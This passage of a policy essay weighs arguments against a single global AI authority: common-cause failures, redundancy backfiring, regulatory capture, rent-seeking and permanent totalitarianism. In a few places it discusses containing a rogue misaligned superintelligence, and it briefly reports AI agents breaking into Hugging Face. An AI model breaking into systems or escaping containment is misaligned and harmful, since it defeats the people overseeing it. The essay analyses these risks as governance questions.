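Suppose that a tenth of each AI regulator's 10 per cent risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flawed test that all three use. Each regulator then has a shared risk of 1 per cent and a separate risk of 9 per cent. The chance that all three fail separately is 0.09³, or about 0.07 per cent. Adding the shared 1 per cent gives about 1.1 per cent. This modest dependence makes the three regulators more than ten times as likely to fail together as they would be if their risks were independent, but they are still only about one-ninth as likely to all fail as a single authority is to fail.

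More regulators would hardly help. With ten, the risk would still be 1 per cent, because the flawed test would mislead them all. If half of each regulator's risk came from the shared cause, three regulators would fail together 5 per cent of the time, and their advantage over a single authority would shrink to a factor of two. The strength of the single-point-of-failure argument therefore depends heavily on β, which nobody has estimated well outside engineering.

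Shared causes have the opposite effect on the ten governments with germs. They lower the chance of at least one disaster, because accidents are more likely to happen together. If a tenth of each government's 1 per cent risk came from a shared cause, that chance would fall from 9.6 to 8.7 per cent. If all of it did, the chance would be 1 per cent, and an authority with the same weakness would be no safer than the governments it replaced.

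The NRC looks for shared causes of failure among components with the same operating conditions, surroundings, design or maker, and maintenance. Using different designs helps, but they can have a part in common that goes unnoticed. The Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had two kinds of backup pump, one driven by electric motors and one by a steam turbine, so that a fault in one kind of drive would not stop every pump. In 1998 the packing (the seal around a pump's shaft) failed in both kinds. The handbook notes no comparable failure across different kinds of pump between 2006 and 2020, so the variety was probably still worth having.

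A much larger common-cause failure occurred on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update supplied 21 input values where the software expected 20, which made the computers crash, in many cases each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations and some television channels went off the air. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

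Thousands of these organisations had chosen the same security software separately, without a global authority telling them to, and so shared one point of failure. Critics of a single authority can cite the outage as a small example of what they fear, but it also counts against the assumption that many holders will be independent. The damage was limited because the 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, and computers running Apple's systems or Linux kept working. If one supplier had been mandatory worldwide, people would have had far fewer working computers to fall back on.

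CrowdStrike updated so many computers so quickly because attackers look for machines without the latest defences, and a security company tries to protect all its customers before attackers find the ones still exposed. But a mistake in an update can spread just as fast. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages, which limits the harm from a faulty update but delays protection for some customers. A global AI authority with a switch that could halt every dangerous model would have a similar problem if it used the switch by mistake.

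### When backups weaken one another

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards around nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes three ways backups can make a system less safe: an added part can cause the whole system to fail, people can shirk because they expect others to do the work, and feeling safer can encourage them to take more risks.

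Aircraft engines illustrate the danger from an added part. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy the others. In a calculation that Farnam Street quotes, Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures are destructive in this way. If each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing, a plane with one engine crashes 10 per cent of the time. With two engines, the risk falls to 8.2 per cent: a 7.8 per cent chance that at least one engine fails destructively, plus a 0.4 per cent chance that both fail harmlessly but leave the plane without power. With three engines, it rises to 11.5 per cent, higher than with one. Real engines are far more reliable, but the order stays the same if each has a 1 per cent chance of failing. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to give its 777 two engines.

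The calculation combines the weakest-link and best-shot rules because every engine is both a hazard and a backup. The same may be true of countries with advanced AI. A second country with powerful systems could help contain a rogue system built in the first, but it could also build one itself. Whether a third or fourth country makes the world safer depends on how often such failures could be contained. With these numbers, an intermediate number of holders is best.

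Sagan found a military example at Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. The air force kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby so that, if contact with the station was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), American commanders might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun if the bomber had hit the radar. Adding guards can create a similar danger, because each new recruit might be working for the thieves. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

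Shirking is harder to measure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects it among the reviewers of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft without noticing the fault. Norman thinks a smaller group of reviewers might have caught it, though the crash alone doesn't prove this.

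Sagan modelled shirking by assuming that a single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack and that each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop the attack, two guards succeed 84 per cent of the time, five succeed only 56 per cent of the time, and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much this result depends on subtracting a fixed 15 points each time. If each added guard instead lowers every guard's current chance by 15 per cent, the force's chance of success rises to about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn considers this version more plausible because many sites around the world employ large forces, and their managers evidently don't think that six guards are useless.

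Bunn also gave reasons why a larger force might make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight if there were more of them. A larger force also makes it possible to require two people at every sensitive task, so that one traitor cannot act alone. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed how strong these effects are, and proposed using mock attacks to collect some.

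Sagan argues that overconfidence contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Each critical joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that cold weather might stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them about the second ring. Other accounts give more weight to political pressure to launch, or to NASA's habit of accepting risks that nobody could prove were serious. Whichever mattered most, the managers treated the second ring as independent of the first, although the cold stiffened both.

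Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tests Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force that managers keep enlarging until people feel safe. Security rose at first, but it fell before reaching the desired level because more infiltrators got in. Shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not reverse the gains, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The model keeps the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their number grows, so it does not show what would happen if managers also spent more on supervision.

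Even in Sagan's pessimistic model, two guards do better than one, and he was not recommending fewer. His mechanisms are more relevant to how backups work than to whether to have them. National AI regulators working alongside a global authority might stop testing carefully because they trust its verdict, and companies might take greater risks because they expect somebody to catch their mistakes. A lone global inspectorate would have no other agency to leave the work to, but its own staff could still shirk, and its prestige might encourage more overconfidence than a dozen smaller agencies would.

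### Which dangers the argument covers

Both rules apply to an engineered pandemic. Containing the germ is a weakest-link problem, so a single point of control helps if it is reasonably competent. Once the germ has escaped, finding a vaccine is closer to a best-shot problem, because one successful laboratory can supply everyone if it can make enough doses and is willing to share. An authority that controlled the world's dangerous germs would reduce the risk of an outbreak, but it would make a failed response more likely if it also ran the only vaccine programme.

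For misaligned AI, it is harder to say whether concentrating development would be safer. If one superintelligence could overpower every government and every other AI system, the first serious mistake by any developer would be enough for disaster, so having fewer developers would be safer. If others could contain a rogue system, a disaster would also require their defences to fail, so keeping several capable defenders would have some value. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were containable, but they provide little evidence of how a system far more capable than its opponents would behave.

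Developers train their models in similar ways, so the same hidden flaw could affect all of their alignment methods. Merging ten companies into one project would not remove that flaw. A single project might still help by ending the race between companies and using the extra time to look for the flaw, but governments could also create that time by imposing a delay on several companies at once.

The single-point-of-failure argument applies best to a mistaken global ban. Suppose that each of ten regulators governs a tenth of the world's population and has an independent 10 per cent chance of forbidding some valuable medicine. The chance that all ten forbid it is one in ten billion, or about 1 per cent if a tenth of each regulator's risk comes from a cause they all share. With a single world regulator that is equally prone to error, the chance of a global ban is 10 per cent. The average number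 of people under a wrongful ban is the same in both arrangements, and with ten independent regulators there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one makes the mistake. But with ten, patients elsewhere will almost certainly be using the medicine, and their doctors can show the mistaken regulators what it does. The regulators' independence can also defeat a justified ban, however, such as one on an easily made plague.

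A wrong technical standard can spread without a global authority if separate regulators copy one another. Aviation regulators around the world relied heavily on American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Their separate approvals had added little independent checking, but they had kept the power to act alone. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the European Union did so the next day, and the American regulator followed a day later. If the American agency had been the only one with the power to ground planes, the MAX would have kept flying until that agency acted.

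The argument is therefore strong against giving one body the only power to approve, forbid or set standards, because a second body can limit or expose its errors. If one release of a substance or machine could devastate the world, the argument against central control of it is weak, unless the controlling body would be far more careless than the holders it replaced. For AI, the argument's strength depends on whether anyone could contain a misaligned system after its release, which is also one of the main things a regulator would have to judge before approving it.

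## The argument that narrow interests would capture it

A captured regulator tends to repeat the same kind of mistake because somebody profits from it, whereas a regulator that makes honest mistakes is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Since the 1960s, economists have tried to explain how small groups gain this sort of influence over governments. Critics of a single global authority expect such groups to capture it too, on a larger scale.

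### Why small groups organise

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, contrary to a common assumption. If a lobbying campaign would win lower taxes for every firm in an industry, each firm has a reason to let the others pay for it, because firms that paid nothing would benefit too. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so self-interested members will contribute nothing even if they all agree on the goal.

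A small group can avoid this problem if one member's share of the benefit is larger than the cost of the whole campaign, because that member gains even after paying for everything. A member will pay if F > C/V, where F is the fraction of the group's gain that goes to that member, C is the cost of the campaign and V is the gain to the whole group. The group will usually still spend less than would be best for it, and its largest member will bear more than a fair share of the cost.

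A small group has more to gain from capturing an authority that governs more people. If a rule took one dollar from each of the world's 8 billion people and gave the money to a group of 10,000, each member would receive $800,000. In a country of 80 million people, the same rule would bring each member only $8,000. Each person who pays would lose one dollar either way, and so would have no more reason to resist the global rule than the national one, but the group would gain a hundred times as much from the global rule. If a successful campaign for the rule cost $100 million at either level, the group would lose money in the country, where the rule would raise only $80 million, but would receive 80 times the campaign's cost at the global level.

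By Olson's reasoning, though, a group of 10,000 is too large to organise easily. No member would spend $100 million to gain $800,000. Such a group must either force its members to pay or offer a private benefit to those who do. The American Medical Association, for example, gave doctors medical journals and help against malpractice suits, and Olson regarded its political power as a by-product of these services. Ten companies that shared the $8 billion equally would need neither, because each would receive $800 million and could pay for the campaign alone and still make a large profit.

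The example also assumes that the group stays the same size while the jurisdiction grows. If a national group of 10,000 farmers becomes a global group of a million, each member gets $8,000 again and the group is harder to organise. A larger jurisdiction therefore mainly helps industries in which a few firms serve the whole world, such as frontier AI and advanced chip manufacturing.

Most of Olson's evidence came from the United States. In an official index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Farmers, the largest group in the early American population, had no lasting national lobby until after the Civil War. But Olson also found that small groups did much worse on questions that divided the whole nation. Single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while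 business as a whole failed to stop welfare laws and progressive taxation because trade unions and other large organisations opposed it. An AI company would probably find it easier to change the wording of a safety test than to win a public argument about whether to build superintelligence.

### What industries want from a regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now closely associate it with that idea.

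Stigler argued that an industry with political influence usually seeks limits on new entrants rather than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while a limit on entry lets the existing firms keep the gain. When he wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Industries also ask for rules that hold back substitutes for what they sell. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

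A licence to develop AI, such as the one Aguirre proposes, also limits entry to the market. Stigler's theory predicts that established developers would come to favour licensing, especially if the conditions were expensive to meet. This could happen even if the conditions were sensible. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman, who points out that rules can improve health or safety overall and still favour large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and big companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators.

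A licensing office that kept out newcomers to please existing companies would not necessarily make the world more dangerous. The public would pay higher prices and lose some useful inventions, but if any developer could cause a disaster, having fewer developers would reduce the number of possible sources. The danger would come from giving established companies an easier test. They are likely to want one because a delayed release costs them money, while most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

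Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his conclusions. He tried to use the size of 11 occupations and their concentration in cities to predict when American states had begun to license them, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". But he also noted that occupations with a national job market, such as engineers and college teachers, had no licensing or only partial licensing. Stigler reasoned that if one state made such workers scarce and expensive, employers would recruit in another. An industry that captured a global authority would not have this problem, because its customers would have nowhere else to buy.

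He also saw a limit to what a small group can get. In his account, democratic governments carry out all the strongly felt preferences of majorities and ignore many of their weaker ones. People overlook the loss of a dollar, but they are unlikely to overlook a threat to their lives if they can see it. They may not see a threat from AI, because the evidence is in technical tests that few people outside the industry understand.

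### Spending to win the prize

In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that competition for political favours is itself wasteful. A firm that hires lawyers and lobbyists to win a monopoly is using people who could have produced something. Economists call the income from such a privilege a rent, and the effort to win it rent-seeking.

Tullock later modelled this competition as a kind of lottery. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, set out the mathematics. Suppose that n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival that spends x therefore expects to gain:

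(x ÷ total spending) × V − x

Each extra dollar improves a rival's chances, but by less than the dollar before it. The contest settles where one more dollar would add exactly one dollar to a rival's expected winnings. For equal rivals, this happens when each spends V(n − 1)/n². Multiplying by n gives the total:

total spending = V × (n − 1)/n

Two rivals for a prize of $8 billion would together spend $4 billion, or half its value. Ten would spend $7.2 billion, or 90 per cent. As the number of rivals grows, their total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

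This result assumes that the rivals are equally good at buying influence, value the prize equally and are indifferent to risk, so that a one-in-ten chance of $10 is worth as much to them as a certain $1. Cornes and Hartley (2000) proved in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion* that unequal rivals spend less than the formula predicts. They also showed that enough strong rivals will drive the weak ones out of the contest. If influence costs a weak rival 25 per cent more than a strong one, five strong rivals are enough to make the weak one give up. Poor countries and small campaign groups might stay out of a contest for influence over a global authority for the same reason.

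Tullock noticed that real rent-seekers seem to spend far less than his theory suggests. One explanation, which Hillman and Ursprung accept, is that democratic politicians have to hide their favours from voters, which limits what they can give. In one of Tullock's examples, a government that wants to please bus drivers runs nearly empty buses to create more jobs for them, since openly raising their pay would attract attention. Another explanation is Olson's free riding, which greatly reduces spending in the model. Two companies competing for $8 billion would together spend $4 billion. If the rivals are instead two loose groups of 10,000 people, each of whom would gain $800,000, the predicted total is only $400,000, because each member considers only his or her own gain. The predictions of heavy spending therefore apply mainly to rivals that can act as one, such as companies, governments and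 ruling parties.

Hillman and Ursprung expect more rent-seeking under autocracy, where rulers can hand out favours openly and people can ask for them in person. A treaty body might fall somewhere between autocracy and democracy. Its officials would not have to win elections, but some of its member states would have voters and a free press.

### Having power and wanting to use it well

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, applied this way of thinking to Bostrom's case for global governance. He left aside the harm that a surveillance state would do to freedom and asked only whether it would make catastrophe less likely. He concluded that it would probably do the opposite. (He also argued that faster invention would produce protective technologies, which is a case for many inventors.)

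Bostrom wrote that effective global governance would make it "trivial" to stop states from using a devastating technology, since the authority could forbid it. Tabarrok replied that having the power to forbid something does not give anyone a reason to do so. National governments can already charge drivers for congestion, but few do. Many subsidise fossil fuels and farming that pollute their own air and water. Neither a lack of power nor foreign competition explains these failures, so a world government whose officials had similar incentives would probably fail in similar ways. Tabarrok thinks it would do worse, because it would have billions more taxpayers to share the cost of each favour and more layers of officials to supervise.

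He is right that a case for a global authority has to explain why its officials would want to reduce catastrophic risk, but Bostrom may not have overlooked this. Officials can fail to adopt a solution even when it would be trivial to carry out, and Bostrom listed capture among the drawbacks of world government. Farm subsidies are also a poor guide to how officials would treat a disaster that could kill them and their families.

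*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) extends the argument to national rules for AI. It notes that at a US Senate hearing in 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. It also describes how American environmental campaigners won a powerful law in the 1970s, the National Environmental Policy Act, which now exempts some oil and gas projects but holds up solar and wind farms. Tabarrok thinks AI safety campaigners should expect their own victories to turn out no better.

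A commenter called tlevin answered that this shows only that governments will regulate AI badly by default, not that campaigning for a specific, well-designed rule does more harm than good. tlevin listed rules that had worked, including the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. Another commenter, Mjreard, pointed out that AI safety campaigners are also a small, organised interest group that competes with the selfish ones. Olson's theory allows for this, because it predicts that motivated minorities will have great influence, and some minorities are motivated by the public good. But the companies have far more money than the campaigners, and would at the global level too.

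### Whether rival factions would block one another

Tabarrok calls the power to decide which technologies the world may have "the ultimate prize" for anyone whose interests are narrower than humanity's. James Madison answered a similar fear in Federalist No. 10, published in 1787. Opponents of the proposed American constitution thought so large a republic could not remain free, but Madison argued that it would be safer than a small one. A larger republic contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing everyone else. If a majority does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. A religious sect might take over one state, but the many sects elsewhere would keep it from controlling the union. By this reasoning, a world authority should be the hardest to capture.

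Madison's argument applies best to capture by a single nation or religion. India, the most populous country, has less than a fifth of the world's people, and no religion has a majority. But the argument offers little reassurance about lobbyists, because Madison was worried about majorities and expected voters to defeat any minority faction at the polls. Olson and Stigler explained that voters often fail to do so because people who lose only a dollar each do not notice, or do not think it worth their time to object.

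Madison's reply also depends on how the authority makes decisions. Rival factions can block one another's favours if a new rule needs the votes of many members, but if one office controls the technology, they compete for that office. Their number then no longer protects anyone, because one of them will win, however small each faction's chance. The council in MIRI's draft treaty would at first have little of the variety of factions that Madison relied on. The American and Chinese vetoes could stop favours to either country alone, but they would not protect the rest of the world from a bargain that suited both.

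The legal scholar Ilya Somin, whose objections to world government appear below, offers a further reason not to rely on a balance of factions. Writing for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, he warns that a small yearly risk of takeover adds up. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Over a century, the risk would be 63 per cent. Somin gives it as 37 per cent, which is the chance that the government would remain a democracy (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). The correct figure strengthens his warning, although the 1 per cent is only an illustration.

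### A ruler's stake in the world

Tabarrok also claims that a ruling group, such as an oligarchy or a government devoted to one race or religion, might kill billions of people and consider itself better off. He cites the death tolls of past states as support.

Olson's later work gives a reason to doubt this argument. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares a roving bandit, who steals whatever he can and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down, becomes a dictator and steals through taxes. The stationary bandit gains when his subjects produce more, so he has a reason to keep the peace and provide public goods.

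Suppose a ruling group takes 30 per cent of world output. A policy that brings the group $1 billion but lowers world output by $10 billion would cost it $3 billion, so the group would reject the policy. An industry that receives only 0.1 per cent of world output would gain $1 billion from the same policy and lose $10 million, so it would accept. An authority controlled by a narrow industry could therefore be more reckless than one controlled by a dictator.

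Olson saw that this restraint depends on how long a ruler expects to stay in power. A dictator who fears losing power soon will seize any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in the time he has left. A secure ruler is more moderate but also harder to remove. And some rulers care more about ideology than revenue.

Advanced AI might weaken the restraint further. Olson's bandit protects his subjects because their work makes him rich. If machines did most of the work, his stake in the world's output would still give him a reason to protect the machines, but he could harm much of the population and lose very little.

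Human extinction would kill the rulers too, so they would have as much personal reason as anyone to prevent it, though they might still misjudge the risk or choose to take it. Tabarrok's claim is therefore most plausible for disasters that the rulers expect to survive, which could include some that meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

### Dangerous technology in the authority's own hands

According to Tabarrok, a global surveillance state would deliberately look for black balls, because it would need better technology than its subjects to stay in power. It would develop weapons and tools of control for itself while suppressing inventions that might enrich a new class, since such a class could demand a share of political power, as Europe's merchants and industrialists once did from the landowners. Bostrom's article lends this some support. The High-tech Panopticon needs AI that can watch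 everyone, and Bostrom mentions that a global institution could keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to break away.

The argument is persuasive about surveillance software and armed drones, which help a few people control many. It is less persuasive about biological weapons, which Tabarrok also lists. A government without foreign enemies would gain little from a plague that could kill its own officials and taxpayers. Rivalry drives much of the demand for dangerous weapons, and the two superpowers would hardly have built 70,000 warheads without fearing each other.

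A world authority might own fewer weapons but have less to deter it from using them. Somin points out that fear of retaliation has helped prevent nuclear war since 1945. If a world government had the only nuclear weapons and became a tyranny, it could destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others, and nobody could strike back. He adds that dictators who use poison gas on their own people today have at least some fear of foreign intervention.

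One of Tabarrok's readers objected that a state with overwhelmingly powerful AI would have no reason to kill dissenters or look for scapegoats, because nothing could threaten it. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom had not assumed such a state, and that an aligned superintelligence serving a government need not be good for everyone else. The objection shows at most that cruelty would be unnecessary, and it gives the rulers no reason to share what they have.

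How far the argument applies also depends on the authority's purpose. An inspectorate with no army and no population to govern would have little use for new weapons. A single international project to build superintelligence would be developing a dangerous technology from the start, whether or not Tabarrok is right about motives. National governments already have some of the motives he describes. In his 2024 post, he noted that they had restricted civilian nuclear power while racing to build bombs, and he expected the same with AI. David Mathers, another commenter, replied that a government can pursue military AI whether or not it regulates companies. He added that slowing commercial research would also slow military AI, since the two share much of their basic science.

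### Lost exit and ignorant voters

Somin supports free trade and nearly open borders and considers nationalism one of the great evils of the modern world, but he opposes world government because nobody could leave it. People who move to a better-run country are, in his phrase, voting with their feet. He thinks they choose more carefully than they do at the ballot box, because one vote almost never decides an election, while moving changes their lives. Countries also compete for workers and investment. A government that serves a narrow group may lose both to other countries, but a world government would have no competitors.

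He concedes that a world government might let people move more freely across today's national borders, but he doubts that it would, since many governments restrict movement even within their own countries. The concession still matters, because being able to leave is a weak protection for most people now. Fewer than one person in twenty lives outside their country of birth, and the people who most need to leave are often those no country will admit.

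Companies can leave more easily, so an AI developer can escape a corrupt licensing office by moving to another country, but it can escape a careful one the same way. Supporters of a global authority want to close this route. Losing the option to leave is therefore a good argument against global control of matters such as most taxes, where a bad rule mainly hurts the people under it. It is a weaker argument where one careless country could endanger all the others. A treaty body for AI would also leave people free to flee a bad police force or a failing economy, because it would govern neither.

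Somin also argues that it is rational for most people to learn little about politics, since a single vote hardly ever matters. He expects this ignorance to grow under a world government, whose business would be much larger and more complicated. He asks how well Americans would understand the problems of Africans or Chinese.

The size of the electorate adds less to this problem than it seems. If the chance of casting the deciding vote falls in proportion to the number of voters, it is a hundred times smaller among 8 billion people than among 80 million, but even among 80 million it is too small to make anyone study a budget. For voters who care about other people, the larger number affected would also make up for the smaller chance of deciding the result. Distance and complexity are more serious problems. A treaty body would involve no world election, so voters would have to judge how their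 own diplomats had behaved in technical negotiations. The companies affected by the rules would usually know far more about those negotiations than voters did, which would give lobbyists an advantage whatever the size of the electorate.

### Narrow and temporary powers

Several readers complained that Tabarrok had exaggerated Bostrom's position by writing that, for Bostrom, even a small belief in the vulnerable world hypothesis requires constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. Bostrom applies that requirement to one kind of invention, a biological technology so powerful that a single attacker could kill billions. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording had been careless, but maintained that a worldwide surveillance state would do more harm than good even in the biological case, because its rulers might not use it to stop the attack.

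Another reply was that the powers could be temporary. If the most dangerous period lasts only until better defences exist, governments might accept strict monitoring of a few activities until then. Tabarrok answered that this is safe only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back. Those who propose the powers do need to show how that would work. Capture makes this harder, because groups that had come to profit from the powers would lobby to keep them.

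Tabarrok's own conclusions fit better with narrow powers. Near the end of his 2022 essay, he accepts that a moderate increase in the policing of specific technologies could reduce some large risks, and he notes that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. He still worries that peaceful countries would obey the rules while aggressive ones ignored them. But most of his argument is about a state that watches and controls everyone. It does not easily apply to a body that counts chips and could not take money from anyone or decide which companies may compete.

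A narrow power can still be worth a great deal. If a company's next model needed slightly more computation than MIRI's draft treaty allows, a small increase in that limit might be worth billions of dollars to the company, and hardly anyone outside the industry would understand the change.

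## The argument that a bad global government might never end

Governments that fall into the wrong hands usually lose power eventually, because foreign armies defeat them, their own people rebel or their leaders lose heart. Critics of a single global authority fear that it might avoid all three, so that anyone who captured it would hold power permanently. The economist Bryan Caplan set out this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

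### How totalitarian states ended

Caplan calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature. Such a government has a single party under one leader and an ideology that covers all of life. It rules through police terror and controls the armed forces, the media and the economy. His main cases are the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and China under Mao. He is not writing about ordinary authoritarian governments, which have been much more durable.

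None of the three stayed totalitarian for long, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. The Nazis lost power after twelve years only because they lost a world war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan sees every reason to think a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life.

Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, but their successors softened the system. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. The colleagues who removed him ended public discussion of the party's past. But as they aged they ran short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 they chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who began moderate reforms and lost control of them. The Soviet Union broke up six years later. In China,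 Deng Xiaoping won the power struggle that followed Mao's death in 1976 and in effect returned farming to private hands, although the Communist Party kept its monopoly of power.

Caplan thinks these systems collapsed because their new leaders did not want to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the common explanation that the systems did not work, because the regimes were most secure when millions of their subjects were starving, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. More ruthless predecessors could have kept such leaders from power, for example by considering only hardliners for the Soviet leadership, or by killing Deng.

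The new leaders had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this. A regime can cut off contact with foreigners, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow their ideas, and it falls behind until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. Totalitarian rulers therefore had to accept either successors who had lost faith in the system or slow decline.

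A totalitarian world government would face no such choice. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might help it survive, since a dull successor can follow the rule "avoid all change" more reliably than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, because none of them would make the others look bad. By this reasoning, dividing power among several states gives little protection unless at least one of them is free.

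A treaty body that governed only AI would leave nearly 200 countries with their own parties, newspapers and living standards, so its officials could still compare one way of life with another. Caplan would probably reply that narrow bodies grow. He imagines a global environmental agency that could achieve its goals only by running much of its members' economic policy and might eventually turn into a political union. An AI authority could grow the same way if AI came to do most of the world's work.

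### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25 per cent if the number falls to one.

Caplan also gave two estimates for a future in which genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate. His figure is 3 per cent if parents remain free to decide how to use it, and 10 per cent if governments regulate it extensively, because a regime could use it to keep independent thinkers out of the party or to breed a docile population. He thought better surveillance would add less to a regime's lifespan, since the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the greater threat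 to such a regime comes from secret doubters near the top. Brain scans might find them, and drugs that extended a committed leader's life would keep them from inheriting power.

These figures do not fit well with the rest of Caplan's chapter. If the risk is 25 per cent under a single world state and at least 0.1 per cent under every other outcome, an overall risk of 5 per cent means the chance of a single world state is at most about 20 per cent. Yet Caplan also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, his overall estimate should be above 12.5 per cent. He might answer that a world government could leave many countries nominally independent, but then his 0.1 per cent figure looks too low.

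Caplan admits that his estimates involve guesswork and rest on very few cases. The governments of the Soviet bloc fell together, so he counts their collapse as roughly one observation. He gives numbers anyway because readers can then tell which of two "serious" risks a person considers worse, and because people who use numbers have to change their minds consistently when new evidence arrives. The numbers make his reasoning easier to check, but they are not measurements. No world government has ever existed, so there is no historical record of how often one would turn totalitarian. The most useful part of his estimate may be the 250-fold difference in risk between a world with one country and a world with as many as today, because it shows how much his argument depends on people being able to see how other countries live.

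Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agreed that any world government would begin democratically, but he saw at least a modest chance that it would later turn totalitarian, leaving no free country outside it. Bostrom also suggested that a country could conquer the world through a breakthrough in AI, but Caplan doubted this because he thought modern communications would spread the discovery too quickly.

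Caplan accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he thought people had often exaggerated the problems that drastic measures were meant to solve. On the blog Econlib (2008), he warned that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could easily lead to a worse one. Totalitarian governments are also bad at noticing danger, because their officials are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government that became totalitarian might therefore fail to prevent the catastrophes it was created to prevent, although Caplan noted that such regimes can deal very effectively with threats they take seriously.

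### Why permanence matters

Even at 0.5 per cent a year, half the risk that Somin imagined, the chance that a narrow group captures a global authority is about 39 per cent within a century and 92 per cent within five. The consequences depend on how long captured regimes last. If a is the yearly chance of capture, and r is the yearly chance that people overthrow a captured regime and restore an honest one, captures and recoveries balance in the long run when:

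share of time under capture = a ÷ (a + r)

Suppose the yearly chance of capture is 0.5 per cent and the yearly chance of overthrowing a captured regime is r. If r is 5 per cent, a captured regime lasts 20 years on average, and the long-run share of time spent under one is 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 9 per cent. Many countries have spent more of their history than that under bad rulers. If r falls to 0.5 per cent, the share rises to half, and at 0.05 per cent it is 91 per cent. If nobody can ever overthrow a captured regime, the share tends towards 100 per cent, however small the yearly chance of capture.

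Better safeguards against capture achieve much less when recovery is impossible. If a captured authority has a 5 per cent chance of recovery each year, halving the annual risk of capture from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent cuts the share of time it spends captured in the long run from about 9 to about 5 per cent. Without recovery, the same improvement only doubles the average time before capture, from 200 years to 400. An authority with no means of recovery is likely to stay honest for good only if its annual risk of capture keeps falling fast enough for the total over all future years to stay small.

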